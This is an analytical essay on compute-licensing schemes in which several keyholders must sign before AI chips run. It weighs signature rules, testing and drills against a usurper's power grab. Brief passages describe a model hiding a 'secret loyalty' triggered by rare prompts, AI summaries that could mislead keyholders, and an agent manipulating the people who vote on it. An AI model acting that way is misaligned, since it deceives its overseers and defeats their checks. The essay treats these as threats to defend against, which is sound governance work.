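The stricter council is over a hundred times less likely to approve something wrong but fourteen times more likely to deadlock. Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, prefers it. His councils can tolerate deadlock because the software runs without them until it breaks. Chips on expiring licences need consent for every renewal, so a compute-key scheme should give more weight to the risk of deadlock. Buterin also warns that real council members aren't independent.

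L2BEAT, which rates these networks, tries to deal with this in *The Stages Framework* by counting all keys held by one organization as a single council member. By that count, Ronin's five signatures came from two organizations. The framework also requires at least eight members and a 75 percent threshold. In the nine-key example, F1 and F2 would count as one member, leaving eight. Any seven keys would then come from at least six members, and six of eight is exactly 75 percent.

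That would meet L2BEAT's numerical requirements, but counting organizations doesn't account for full domestic capture, in which several separate organizations are captured at once. L2BEAT also asks for members from a diverse set of companies and jurisdictions, but it doesn't specify how many should come from each.

On Base, a network run by the American company Coinbase, nine of twelve members must approve changes, and Coinbase is only one of them. But five of the other eleven were based in the United States in February 2026. If American authorities could pressure all six U.S.-based members, they still couldn't get a change approved, but they could block one, since four refusals are enough. Several of the outside members also run businesses on Base, so they are only partly independent of Coinbase in practice.

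Whoever sets up the scheme can gain control of more keys than these counts suggest. *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (2022) warns that the developer who deploys a multiparty system easily becomes its central point of attack. If one contractor supplies signing devices to all nine keyholders, a hidden flaw in those devices gives the contractor all nine keys, however many the rule requires. The paper proposes letting users audit the deployment, which for compute keys would mean that each keyholder inspects or builds its own device.

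### When one ally joins the usurper

Full domestic capture leaves A1, A2 and I free. If the usurper also wins over one ally, say A1, with a trade deal or a military guarantee, the usurper has seven keys and 7 of 9 fails. The three-group rule fails too, because C and A1 supply the two outside signatures and the usurper already has everything else.

The designer could stop this coalition by raising the threshold to 8 of 9, or by keeping the three groups but requiring three of A1, A2, I and C. The four-and-two rule from earlier (four of the six domestic keys and two of the three foreign ones) already stops it.

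| Rule | Full domestic capture plus one ally | Honest request gets consent | Pairs of keyholders who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 9 | Succeeds | 99.2% | 0 |
| Three-group | Succeeds | 99.0% | 4 |
| 8 of 9 | Stopped | 92.9% | 36 |
| Three-group, three outside signatures | Stopped | 97.6% | 10 |
| Four-and-two | Stopped | 99.1% | 3 |

The last column explains most of the difference in consent. Under 8 of 9, any two absences stop the chips, and nine people form 36 pairs. Under the stricter three-group rule, a company officer and a judge can both be absent without stopping the chips, because each group can spare one member. Only pairs within a group can block: F1 with F2, three pairs among E, L and J, and six among A1, A2, I and C. Both members of a given pair are absent 0.25 percent of the time (0.05²), so ten pairs should cause about 2.5 percent of requests to fail, close to the exact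 figure of 2.4 percent. For the 36 pairs under 8 of 9, the same method gives 9 percent, which is higher than the exact 7.1 percent because it counts cases with three or more absences several times.

The 8 of 9 rule stops every coalition of seven, including many that nobody fears, by giving every pair of keyholders a veto. The compound rule provides vetoes only against the coalitions that seem likely, but it is again weaker against independent mistakes. If each keyholder has a one in ten chance of wrongly signing, a dangerous request gets through about once in 51,000 times under the stricter three-group rule and once in 12 million under 8 of 9.

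The four-and-two rule does even better against this threat. If the usurper might win over any one of the three foreign keyholders, the other two must be able to stop the chips by refusing. Any rule that stops this threat must therefore give a veto to all three foreign pairs, and the four-and-two rule gives a veto to no others. Because those three vetoes are unavoidable, no rule that stops this threat can obtain consent more than 99.3 percent of the time under these assumptions.

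The stricter three-group rule does better in one case, when the executive and the firm capture the court and win over both allies but the citizen panel stays honest. They would then have four domestic keys and two foreign ones, enough for the four-and-two rule, but only two of the three outside signatures that the three-group rule requires. So the choice depends on whether the designer trusts the panel more than the second ally. The panel would have to be well protected to deserve that trust, because the leader can reach its members but not the ally's keyholders.

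None of these repairs works if the usurper wins over two foreign keyholders as well as everyone at home. Stopping that would require giving the remaining foreign keyholder its own veto.

#### If refusals come in groups

These figures change considerably if keyholders refuse for the same reason. Suppose each foreign keyholder still refuses 5 percent of the time, but all three always make the same decision, perhaps because they are in the same trade dispute. The domestic keyholders still decide independently.

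| Rule | All keyholders independent | Foreign keyholders decide together |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 99.997% | 99.8% |
| 7 of 9 | 99.2% | 94.8% |
| All nine | 63.0% | 69.8% |
| Three-group | 99.0% | 94.1% |
| 8 of 9 | 92.9% | 91.9% |
| Three-group, three outside signatures | 97.6% | 94.1% |
| Four-and-two | 99.1% | 94.8% |

Every rule that stops full domestic capture now fails at least 5 percent of the time, because it must let the three foreign keyholders together block a request. The advantage of the stricter three-group rule over the 8-of-9 rule shrinks from almost five percentage points to about two. Requiring a third outside signature no longer raises the failure rate, since the foreign keyholders either all sign or all don't.

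The all-nine rule improves, oddly, because absences that coincide spoil fewer separate requests. It is still hopeless.

Real refusals would probably be correlated in a worse way, because keyholders will sign routine renewals without much thought and then hesitate together over the one controversial request that the operator cares about most. An average consent rate of 95 percent could combine nearly certain consent for ordinary work with about a 50 percent chance of consent for a new military model. It would be useful to estimate consent separately for routine and controversial requests before adopting any of these rules.

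### Each kind of keyholder against each threat

The table below assumes that the rule requires the keyholder's signature and that the keyholder understands the request. Its entries are judgments based on the cases in earlier sections. The last column lists what each keyholder might ask for in exchange for signing honest requests.

| Keyholder | Rogue employee | Company's leaders | Head of government | Foreign state | Company and government together | What it could demand |
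|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company officer | Blocks, unless also disloyal | Leaves open; they appoint the officer | Blocks until the company gives in | Blocks, unless bribed or infiltrated | Leaves open | Little, because leaders can replace the officer |
| Executive or its regulator | Blocks | Blocks | Leaves open | Blocks | Leaves open | Contracts, access to models, political favors |
| Legislature's appointee | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks if the opposition chose the appointee | Blocks | Blocks until secrecy rules isolate the appointee | Spending or policy concessions |
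| Court | Blocks | Blocks, with its own experts | Blocks until the leader replaces the judges | Blocks | Weak, because both parties control the facts | Little; delay is the bigger cost |
| Allied state | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks, unless it gains from the new regime | Blocks others, but not itself | Blocks, unless it shares the benefits | Trade terms, military help, cheap AI services |
| International body | Blocks, slowly | Blocks, slowly | Blocks while its members hold firm | Blocks, unless that state dominates it | Blocks while its members hold firm | Funding, or a share of AI's benefits |
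| Citizen panel | Blocks, slowly | Blocks, with independent advice | Blocks until the leader controls the selection | Weak against propaganda | Weak in secret cases | Compensation or local benefits |

Almost anyone outside the company can stop a rogue employee, so that threat shouldn't influence the choice much. Candidates differ mainly in how well they would resist the head of government, or the company and the government acting together. An opposition appointee and a court with its own engineers are the domestic keyholders most likely to resist, though both can lose their independence over time. Foreign keyholders are the hardest to remove, but they also have the most to demand in return.

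A citizen panel may not suit the most dangerous decisions, though it is appealing because it has little ambition. Chandra and colleagues designed their voting scheme for AI agents whose effects are reversible and whose users form a definable community, such as a city or a scientific consortium. They leave catastrophic and irreversible harm to a separate safety limit that no vote can raise. They also name an unsolved problem with the scheme itself, that the agent might manipulate the people voting on it. A usurper would have a strong motive to use an AI system this way, so a panel is better as one of several signatories than as the deciding one.

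### Armed seizure, where the soldiers may need no key

Soldiers don't fit in the table because they may never ask for a signature, and the choice of keyholders doesn't affect what they can run without one.

It does affect what soldiers gain by rounding up keyholders. They might force all six domestic keyholders to sign, or, if they want to keep the defenders from using AI, kill enough keyholders to stop the chips. Preventing these two attacks requires different rules.

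| Rule | Foreign signatures still needed after soldiers coerce all six domestic keyholders | Fewest domestic keyholders whose deaths stop the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 of 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 of 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Three-group | 1 | 2 |
| Three-group, three outside signatures | 2 | 2 |
| Four-and-two | 2 | 3 |

Under either three-group rule, the two people the soldiers need to kill could be the company's officers, who may well work in the building under attack. A country that expects an invasion should add a third company officer abroad or use the four-and-two rule, which doesn't depend on the company.

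Some blockchain networks let a small group pause everything in an emergency. A similar power over AI chips would let a keyholder who noticed a seizure stop new licences at once, but the pause could become permanent. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* describes two remedies, letting the pause expire automatically or letting a minority of the council lift it. These would make sense for a nationwide pause, but at the captured site they would help the soldiers, who could wait for the pause to expire or coerce the minority into lifting it.

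L2BEAT also proposes testing whether a network would keep its basic guarantees if its council disappeared for good. A compute-key scheme should deliberately fail that test for frontier training, because the keyholders must be able to stop a usurper by not responding. It should pass the test for hospitals, which requires that their models can run under a fallback ruleset or on chips outside the scheme.

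### One company, one country or several

The best rule depends on who runs the project, because the operator's own keys never restrain it.

#### A single company

For a company developing AI under a reasonably healthy government, the main threats are insiders and its own leaders. The company could drop the outside group from the three-group rule and require only one company officer and two of E, L and J. This wouldn't stop full domestic capture, but it would stop the insider, the leaders and even the executive acting with the company, because they would still need the legislature's appointee or the court.

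Dropping the outside group barely improves the chance of consent, which stays at about 99.0 percent. With independent keyholders, that group would hold up only about one request in 2,000. The main benefit to the company is that it avoids giving foreign states bargaining power and having to defend their veto politically. That benefit justifies losing the outside check while the company's AI offers little that other companies can't match. It no longer does if the company gets far enough ahead that its AI could replace the people whose refusal would stop a coup, and by then the government may no longer want to invite anyone else in. The company would do better to write the outside keys into the rules early, to take effect when its models pass a measured level of capability.

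Whoever holds them, the keys must cover what the company does internally, because a chief executive planning a power grab doesn't need to release anything. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* discusses locking a finished model so that outsiders have to approve its release, but points out that this doesn't stop the laboratory from misusing the model internally.

#### A national project

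If a government directs the project, the company's officers and the executive are effectively one party with three keys. Requiring a company officer's signature then adds no protection, and the executive needs only one more signature from the state group.

It would be better to let the executive file requests without holding a key. A licence could require signatures from two of three domestic keyholders (the legislature's appointee, the court and an appointee of the largest opposition party) and two of three foreign keyholders. If each keyholder independently approved 95 percent of honest requests, 98.6 percent of those requests would get enough signatures. Someone who captured all the domestic keyholders and one foreign keyholder would still need a second foreign signature.

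Many governments would refuse to give foreigners a say over a national project. They can still benefit from the domestic half of the rule, which slows down a leader who hasn't yet captured the courts and the legislature. But they should stop claiming that the keys would survive full domestic capture. They should be especially careful if their own executive would be the only licensor. Aarne and Petrie warn that device-by-device licensing would give the local government substantially more power over individual users, which it could abuse.

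#### A multinational project

In a project run by several states, the keyholders represent governments, and the main threat is the host state. If each of the nine founders in MacAskill's proposal for Forethought independently had a 95 percent chance of agreeing to decrypt the model, at least six would agree 99.9 percent of the time.

The two-group alternative requires signatures from two of the four other Five Eyes countries and three of the four chipmaking countries, so the Five Eyes countries acting together would need three more signatures instead of one. Honest requests would still succeed 98.6 percent of the time, but that rate would fall to 93.6 percent if the United States also insisted on a veto. A sole veto for the host would therefore cause many more honest requests to fail than the protection against the host does, although the host will probably demand the veto.

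MacAskill thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy. Part of his reasoning is that few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the median leader in a group is less likely to want this than one picked at random. If each of nine leaders independently had a 10 percent chance of wanting to be a dictator, the chance that a majority did would be about 1 in 1,100. That supports equal votes on the model's weights, but it doesn't help with the project's ordinary decisions, which the United States can make alone.

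Each founder also has to decide who holds its key at home. If prime ministers keep the keys personally, any who stages a self-coup already controls that country's key. A founder could split its key between the government and a parliamentary committee, which is safer but adds another body that could miss a deadline.

The founders may not trust the hardware either. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two security processors in each device, one from each of two rival blocs, and locking the device if their outputs differ. A backdoor in one processor wouldn't be enough to defeat the lock, and countries outside both blocs could trust it as long as the blocs didn't collude. In their rough example, this might raise the cost of the security measures from 5 to 10 percent of the device's cost. Both blocs would still need to trust the enclosure protecting the part that compares the outputs. A company or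 a single country has less reason to pay for this, unless foreign keyholders make it a condition of joining.

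## Testing whether keyholders would refuse, and noticing when they no longer would

Even the right keyholders with the right rule will fail if they sign whatever reaches them. Most requests will be honest and routine, so a keyholder who never reads them could be indistinguishable from a careful one for years. Whoever sets up a keyholder scheme therefore has to decide what information keyholders will get and find a way to check that they use it.

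### What a keyholder has to know

| Question | What the request should contain | How it could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking? | The person responsible, the final user, and whoever gives that user orders | A harmless agency applies on behalf of another one |
| What is the workload? | Whether it trains a model or runs a finished one, which model, and every change since the last approval | One important change sits in a long list of routine ones |
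| How large is it? | Number of chips, total operations and dates | The company splits one large run into several small requests |
| What tests has the model passed? | Who ran them, on which version, and what went wrong | The tests cover an earlier version |

Size is the easiest of these to check. Suppose a company wants 10,000 H100 chips for 30 days to make what it calls a minor update. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. In 30 days, or 2.6 million seconds, the chips would perform about 10²⁵ operations. Ansari notes that EU law presumes a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than this. A minor update should need far less, so the keyholder should ask what the rest is for.

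Hardware might eventually confirm the company's figures. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that chips could report how large a workload is and how long it runs without revealing its contents. Under a scheme in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), operators declare whether each workload is training or inference (running a finished model), and inspectors check for large undeclared workloads. Ansari reports that software classifiers recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative data centers, but nobody has systematically tested them against people trying to disguise a workload.

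### Secrets, and proofs that reveal one fact

A keyholder who learns nothing about a request should refuse it, but few governments would describe a secret military project to nine outsiders. Each keyholder could instead employ engineers with security clearances, who would examine the details and report only their conclusions. The executive usually grants these clearances, so keyholders should also refuse to sign if it revokes them without a good reason.

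Another compromise is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes three uses: proving that a particular model produced an output, that each training step used the declared data and weights, and that the training had some stated property.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, designed a proof of a finished model's test score:

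1. The auditor chooses what to measure, such as performance on a safety test.
2. The company sends a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, which prevents it from substituting another model later.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test questions, so the company can't train the model on them.
4. The company runs the test and proves that the committed model got the claimed score.

Producing the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking it took less than half a second. But these times cover only the main operations, measured separately, and frontier models are much larger. Proving the training itself is far slower. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes for each training step of a small image-recognition network.

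These proofs can't show what a model will be used for. A proof of a model's safety score is equally valid whether the user will be a hospital or a secret police force. The proof also covers only the questions the auditor chose. If a model reveals a secret loyalty in response to one prompt in a million, a test of 1,000 random prompts has about a 0.1 percent chance of triggering it. Keyholders can use proofs to check a company's figures, but they still have to ask who will use the model and who could stop them.

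### How often a secret court says no

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is probably the closest existing thing to a keyholder for classified work. Its judges usually hear only from the government, and critics have long called it a rubber stamp.

A letter from the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) gives two counts of the court's work in 2025. By the department's own count, it filed 254 final applications for surveillance or searches. Of these, 250 asked for electronic surveillance, and the court approved some collection in every one. The courts' administrative office counts proposed applications instead:

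| Result in 2025 | Proposed applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Granted | 157 | 61.1% |
| Modified | 82 | 31.9% |
| Denied in part | 15 | 5.8% |
| Denied in full | 3 | 1.2% |

The government normally has to submit a draft at least seven days before it wants a decision. The court's lawyers question the draft, and the judge indicates what he or she is likely to approve. The government can then change the application or withdraw it. The second count includes those changes and withdrawals, so the court can appear to change or refuse 39 percent of what it sees by that count, but to approve everything by the first.

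Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, made this argument to the Senate. He wrote that the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4 percent of matters over three months in 2013, though what counted as substantive could be a judgment call. He added that American courts refused only five of 13,593 ordinary wiretap applications between 2008 and 2012.

Not every withdrawal amounts to a refusal, though. Companies withdrew 61 of the 207 full notices they filed with the US foreign investment committee (CFIUS) in 2025, but refiled 51 of those 61, according to the National Law Review's *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report*. Compute keyholders should record why an applicant withdrew a request and, if the applicant resubmitted it, what had changed.

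Even attentive judges can approve a bad application if they depend on the applicant for the facts. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. Four judges in turn had approved the surveillance. According to an account in the Congressional Record (2024), judges on the surveillance court must review each renewal as strictly as the original application, with reports on how the government used its earlier authority. Renewable compute licences should work the same way, but the Page case shows that a fresh review helps less if the information comes from the same source.

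Keyholders could appoint an adviser to argue against each large request. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) describes limits on sharing Americans' identities when agencies vet foreign travelers, imposed after an outside adviser alerted the court to the risk. The post raises the concern that the limits go too far, but the adviser evidently influenced the outcome. Keyholders should also work outside the applicant's building. Walton mentions that the surveillance court had its offices in the Justice Department's headquarters until 2009.

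An approval rate doesn't show whether keyholders are paying attention, because careful keyholders who receive only good requests would approve as many as careless keyholders would.

### Minot and Malmstrom

On 29 August 2007, Air Force crews at Minot, North Dakota, loaded a B-52 with cruise missiles that should all have carried dummy warheads, but the six under one wing carried nuclear ones. The crews who collected, moved and loaded the missiles had each failed to check them properly, and a member of the flight crew inspected only the missiles under the other wing, which did have dummies. The bomber stood on the tarmac overnight without the usual nuclear guard and flew to Louisiana the next day. Nobody realized for about 36 hours that the warheads had left storage.

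The Air Force already had the two-person rule and several layers of checks, but each crew apparently relied on an earlier crew's check. Keyholders could easily do the same if they see that a respected judge has already signed. They should share questions and evidence freely but keep their decisions secret until everyone has answered or the deadline has passed.

In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that missile launch officers at Malmstrom, in Montana, had cheated on a monthly proficiency test, some by texting the answers to others. The inquiry soon involved 92 of the base's roughly 190 launch officers, including some who had known about the cheating but not taken part. The pass mark was 90 percent, but officers believed they needed 100 because commanders used the scores to decide promotions. Because of the cheating, commanders could learn very little from the high scores about what their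 officers knew.

### If an AI reads the requests first

Keyholders with hundreds of requests to read will want AI to summarize them and recommend a decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did a labeling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favorably.

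*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes between the error of following bad automated advice and that of missing problems the tool didn't flag. Missed problems are the greater danger for keyholders, because an AI report that flags no problems could make them stop looking. The paper also notes that people rely on AI less if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. A keyholder could write down a provisional decision, then read the AI's advice and explain any change of mind.

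The AI could also help by pointing to particular lines in the request that the keyholder could quickly check. *Trusting the Tool* reports that AI explanations can increase overreliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone. Nobody seems to have tested this on officials with a veto over AI, so the size of the effect on them is unknown.

The keyholders should use different AI systems, and none of those systems should come from the company making the request. If all nine keyholders used the same model, a single flaw or secret loyalty in it could mislead them all.

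### Test requests with a known right answer

The most direct way to find out whether keyholders would refuse a bad request is to send them one:

1. An independent tester, whom neither the company nor the executive appoints, writes a request that a careful keyholder should refuse.
2. The tester leaves a sealed copy with two other bodies. Nobody can then submit a real improper request and call it a test after getting caught.
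3. The tester sends the request through the usual channel. Its nonces (the one-time numbers in a licence request) belong to no real chip, so the signatures can't start anything.
4. The tester records who signs, who refuses and who asks questions, and tells the keyholders within a day.

A tester might request ten times as many chips as the workload needs, or rely on tests of an older model. The tester might also hide a change to the approval rule in a routine renewal, or send a request at midnight marked "urgent" with the safety results missing. A keyholder who refuses everything would pass all these tests, so the tester should also track how often each keyholder delays or refuses honest requests.

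The first test would catch a keyholder who signs everything. But one who signs 20 percent of bad requests has a 51 percent chance of passing three tests in a row and an 11 percent chance of passing ten. To be 95 percent confident that a keyholder signs fewer than 10 percent of bad requests, the tester would need to see 29 passes in a row. With monthly tests, that takes almost two and a half years, and the keyholder may have left by then.

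Sending the same test to every keyholder also helps show whether they make their mistakes independently. If two keyholders each sign 20 percent of bad requests, and their mistakes are independent, both should sign the same bad request about 4 percent of the time. If the rate is much higher, they may be relying on the same adviser.

These tests measure attention, but a judge who spots a faulty form may still give in when the president calls. If one mistake can end a career, keyholders could also start warning one another about the tests, much as missile officers at Malmstrom shared exam answers. The tester should have no power to dismiss anyone. Otherwise, a leader who controlled the tester could use a failed test to remove a stubborn keyholder.

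### Drills with people missing or under threat

In the simplest drill, the tester picks two keyholders at random and tells them not to answer for a week. The others find out whether the rules for vacancies and alternates work, and whether a legitimate renewal still goes through.

In a duress drill, one keyholder pretends to be held captive. The tester measures how long the others take to notice and stop the signing service from using that person's key. If they take four days and licences last one day, real captors could benefit from the key for about five days.

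Somebody should also check that the chips stop working without a valid licence. An outside inspector can choose some chips at random and let their licences lapse. If 5 percent of the chips at a site have a hidden bypass, a sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labor.

Drills can also reveal weaknesses. In a 2013 exercise at Malmstrom, guards failed to retake a captured missile silo quickly enough, the Associated Press later reported, citing an internal Air Force review.

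A drill could hide a real plot, since people who see something alarming may assume it is part of the exercise. At least one foreign keyholder should know the schedule in advance, and no drill should suspend any normal rules.

### When the match between keys and threats is lost

A good set of keyholders can become a bad one without any change to the scheme. The Supreme Court's *Slaughter* decision, for example, made many American regulators much weaker protection against a president in a single morning. Keyholders should review the list of keys that each threat could control at least once a year, and also after these events:

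| Event | What to check |
|---|---|
| Election, at home or in an allied state | Has one leader gained influence over more keys? Would the ally still refuse? |
| Merger or large contract | Do two keyholders now share an owner, a funder or a supplier? |
| Court ruling or new law | Can someone now dismiss or compel a keyholder who used to have protection? |
| Change of staff | Who has the departing person's access? Does the successor understand the requests? |

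Other changes are gradual, so keyholders should watch for these signs between reviews:

- One person or party has appointed enough keyholders to approve a request, or needs only one more.
- Acting officials hold keys. The person who chose them can often replace them at will.
- Emergency exemptions cover more work each year.
- Licences get longer, usually because someone finds renewals inconvenient.
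- Keyholders receive less information, or receive it later.
- Keyholders stop asking questions, although the requests are no better than before.
- More computing power lies outside the scheme.

The last sign is easy to miss when the scheme's coverage seems to be improving. If the share of chips with locks rises from 90 to 95 percent while the total number of chips grows tenfold, there will be five times as many chips without locks.

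American surveillance in 2026 showed several of these signs at once. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, the surveillance court criticized the FBI's search filters in March but authorized another year of collection. The law behind the surveillance lapsed on 12 June, but collection continued because the court's order lasts until March 2027. The country had an acting intelligence director until late July. The government had until 13 September to publish the ruling or a summary, but had done neither by late October.

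None of this proves abuse. The Volokh Conspiracy explains that officials did not originally consider filtering results to be a separate search, and that they now record and restrict such filtering. But members of Congress had to consider renewing the program while the ruling was still secret from the public.

Publishing regular figures makes it easier to notice when keyholders become less willing to refuse. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* lists how many applications the court granted, modified and denied each year, and names the outside advisers it appointed. Keyholders could publish the same information about the requests they receive, along with their test results.

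Outside observers would also help, as long as the people they watch don't control their access. The Justice Department wrote the rules for congressional observers at the surveillance court, and Senators Grassley and Durbin objected that the department was keeping out staff who were legally entitled to attend.

### Emergency licences

A government fighting a cyberattack may need more computing power within the hour. If the scheme has no quick way to approve this, somebody will probably build a secret way around it. But if quick approval is too convenient, it will become routine. American surveillance law deals with this by letting the attorney general start emergency surveillance without a court order if the government then applies for one within seven days.

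Under the four-and-two rule for the nine-key example, an emergency licence could require three domestic signatures and one foreign one. If each keyholder independently signs 95 percent of honest requests, this raises the chance of consent from 99.1 percent to 99.98 percent. Full domestic capture still wouldn't be enough to get a licence, but a usurper who had also won over one ally could get one. The licence therefore needs strict limits:

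- It lasts 72 hours, and the keyholders can grant only two a year.
- It covers a fixed number of chips and only models that the keyholders have already approved.
- It can't authorize training, changes to the rules or the replacement of a keyholder.
- Every keyholder learns of it immediately, including those abroad.
- Any further use needs a new request under the ordinary rule.

With these limits, the usurper would get six days of emergency use a year. Without the limit of two licences a year, they could get 122 in a row and run the chips all year. The signing service should enforce the limit automatically, because a leader can always call a third emergency an exception.

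Within 30 days, reviewers who neither requested nor approved the licence should check whether the emergency was real and whether the chips did only what the request described. They should publish as much of their findings as they safely can. If most of the emergencies were ordinary work that missed a deadline, the scheme needs more alternates or a few spare days on its normal licences rather than a wider exemption.
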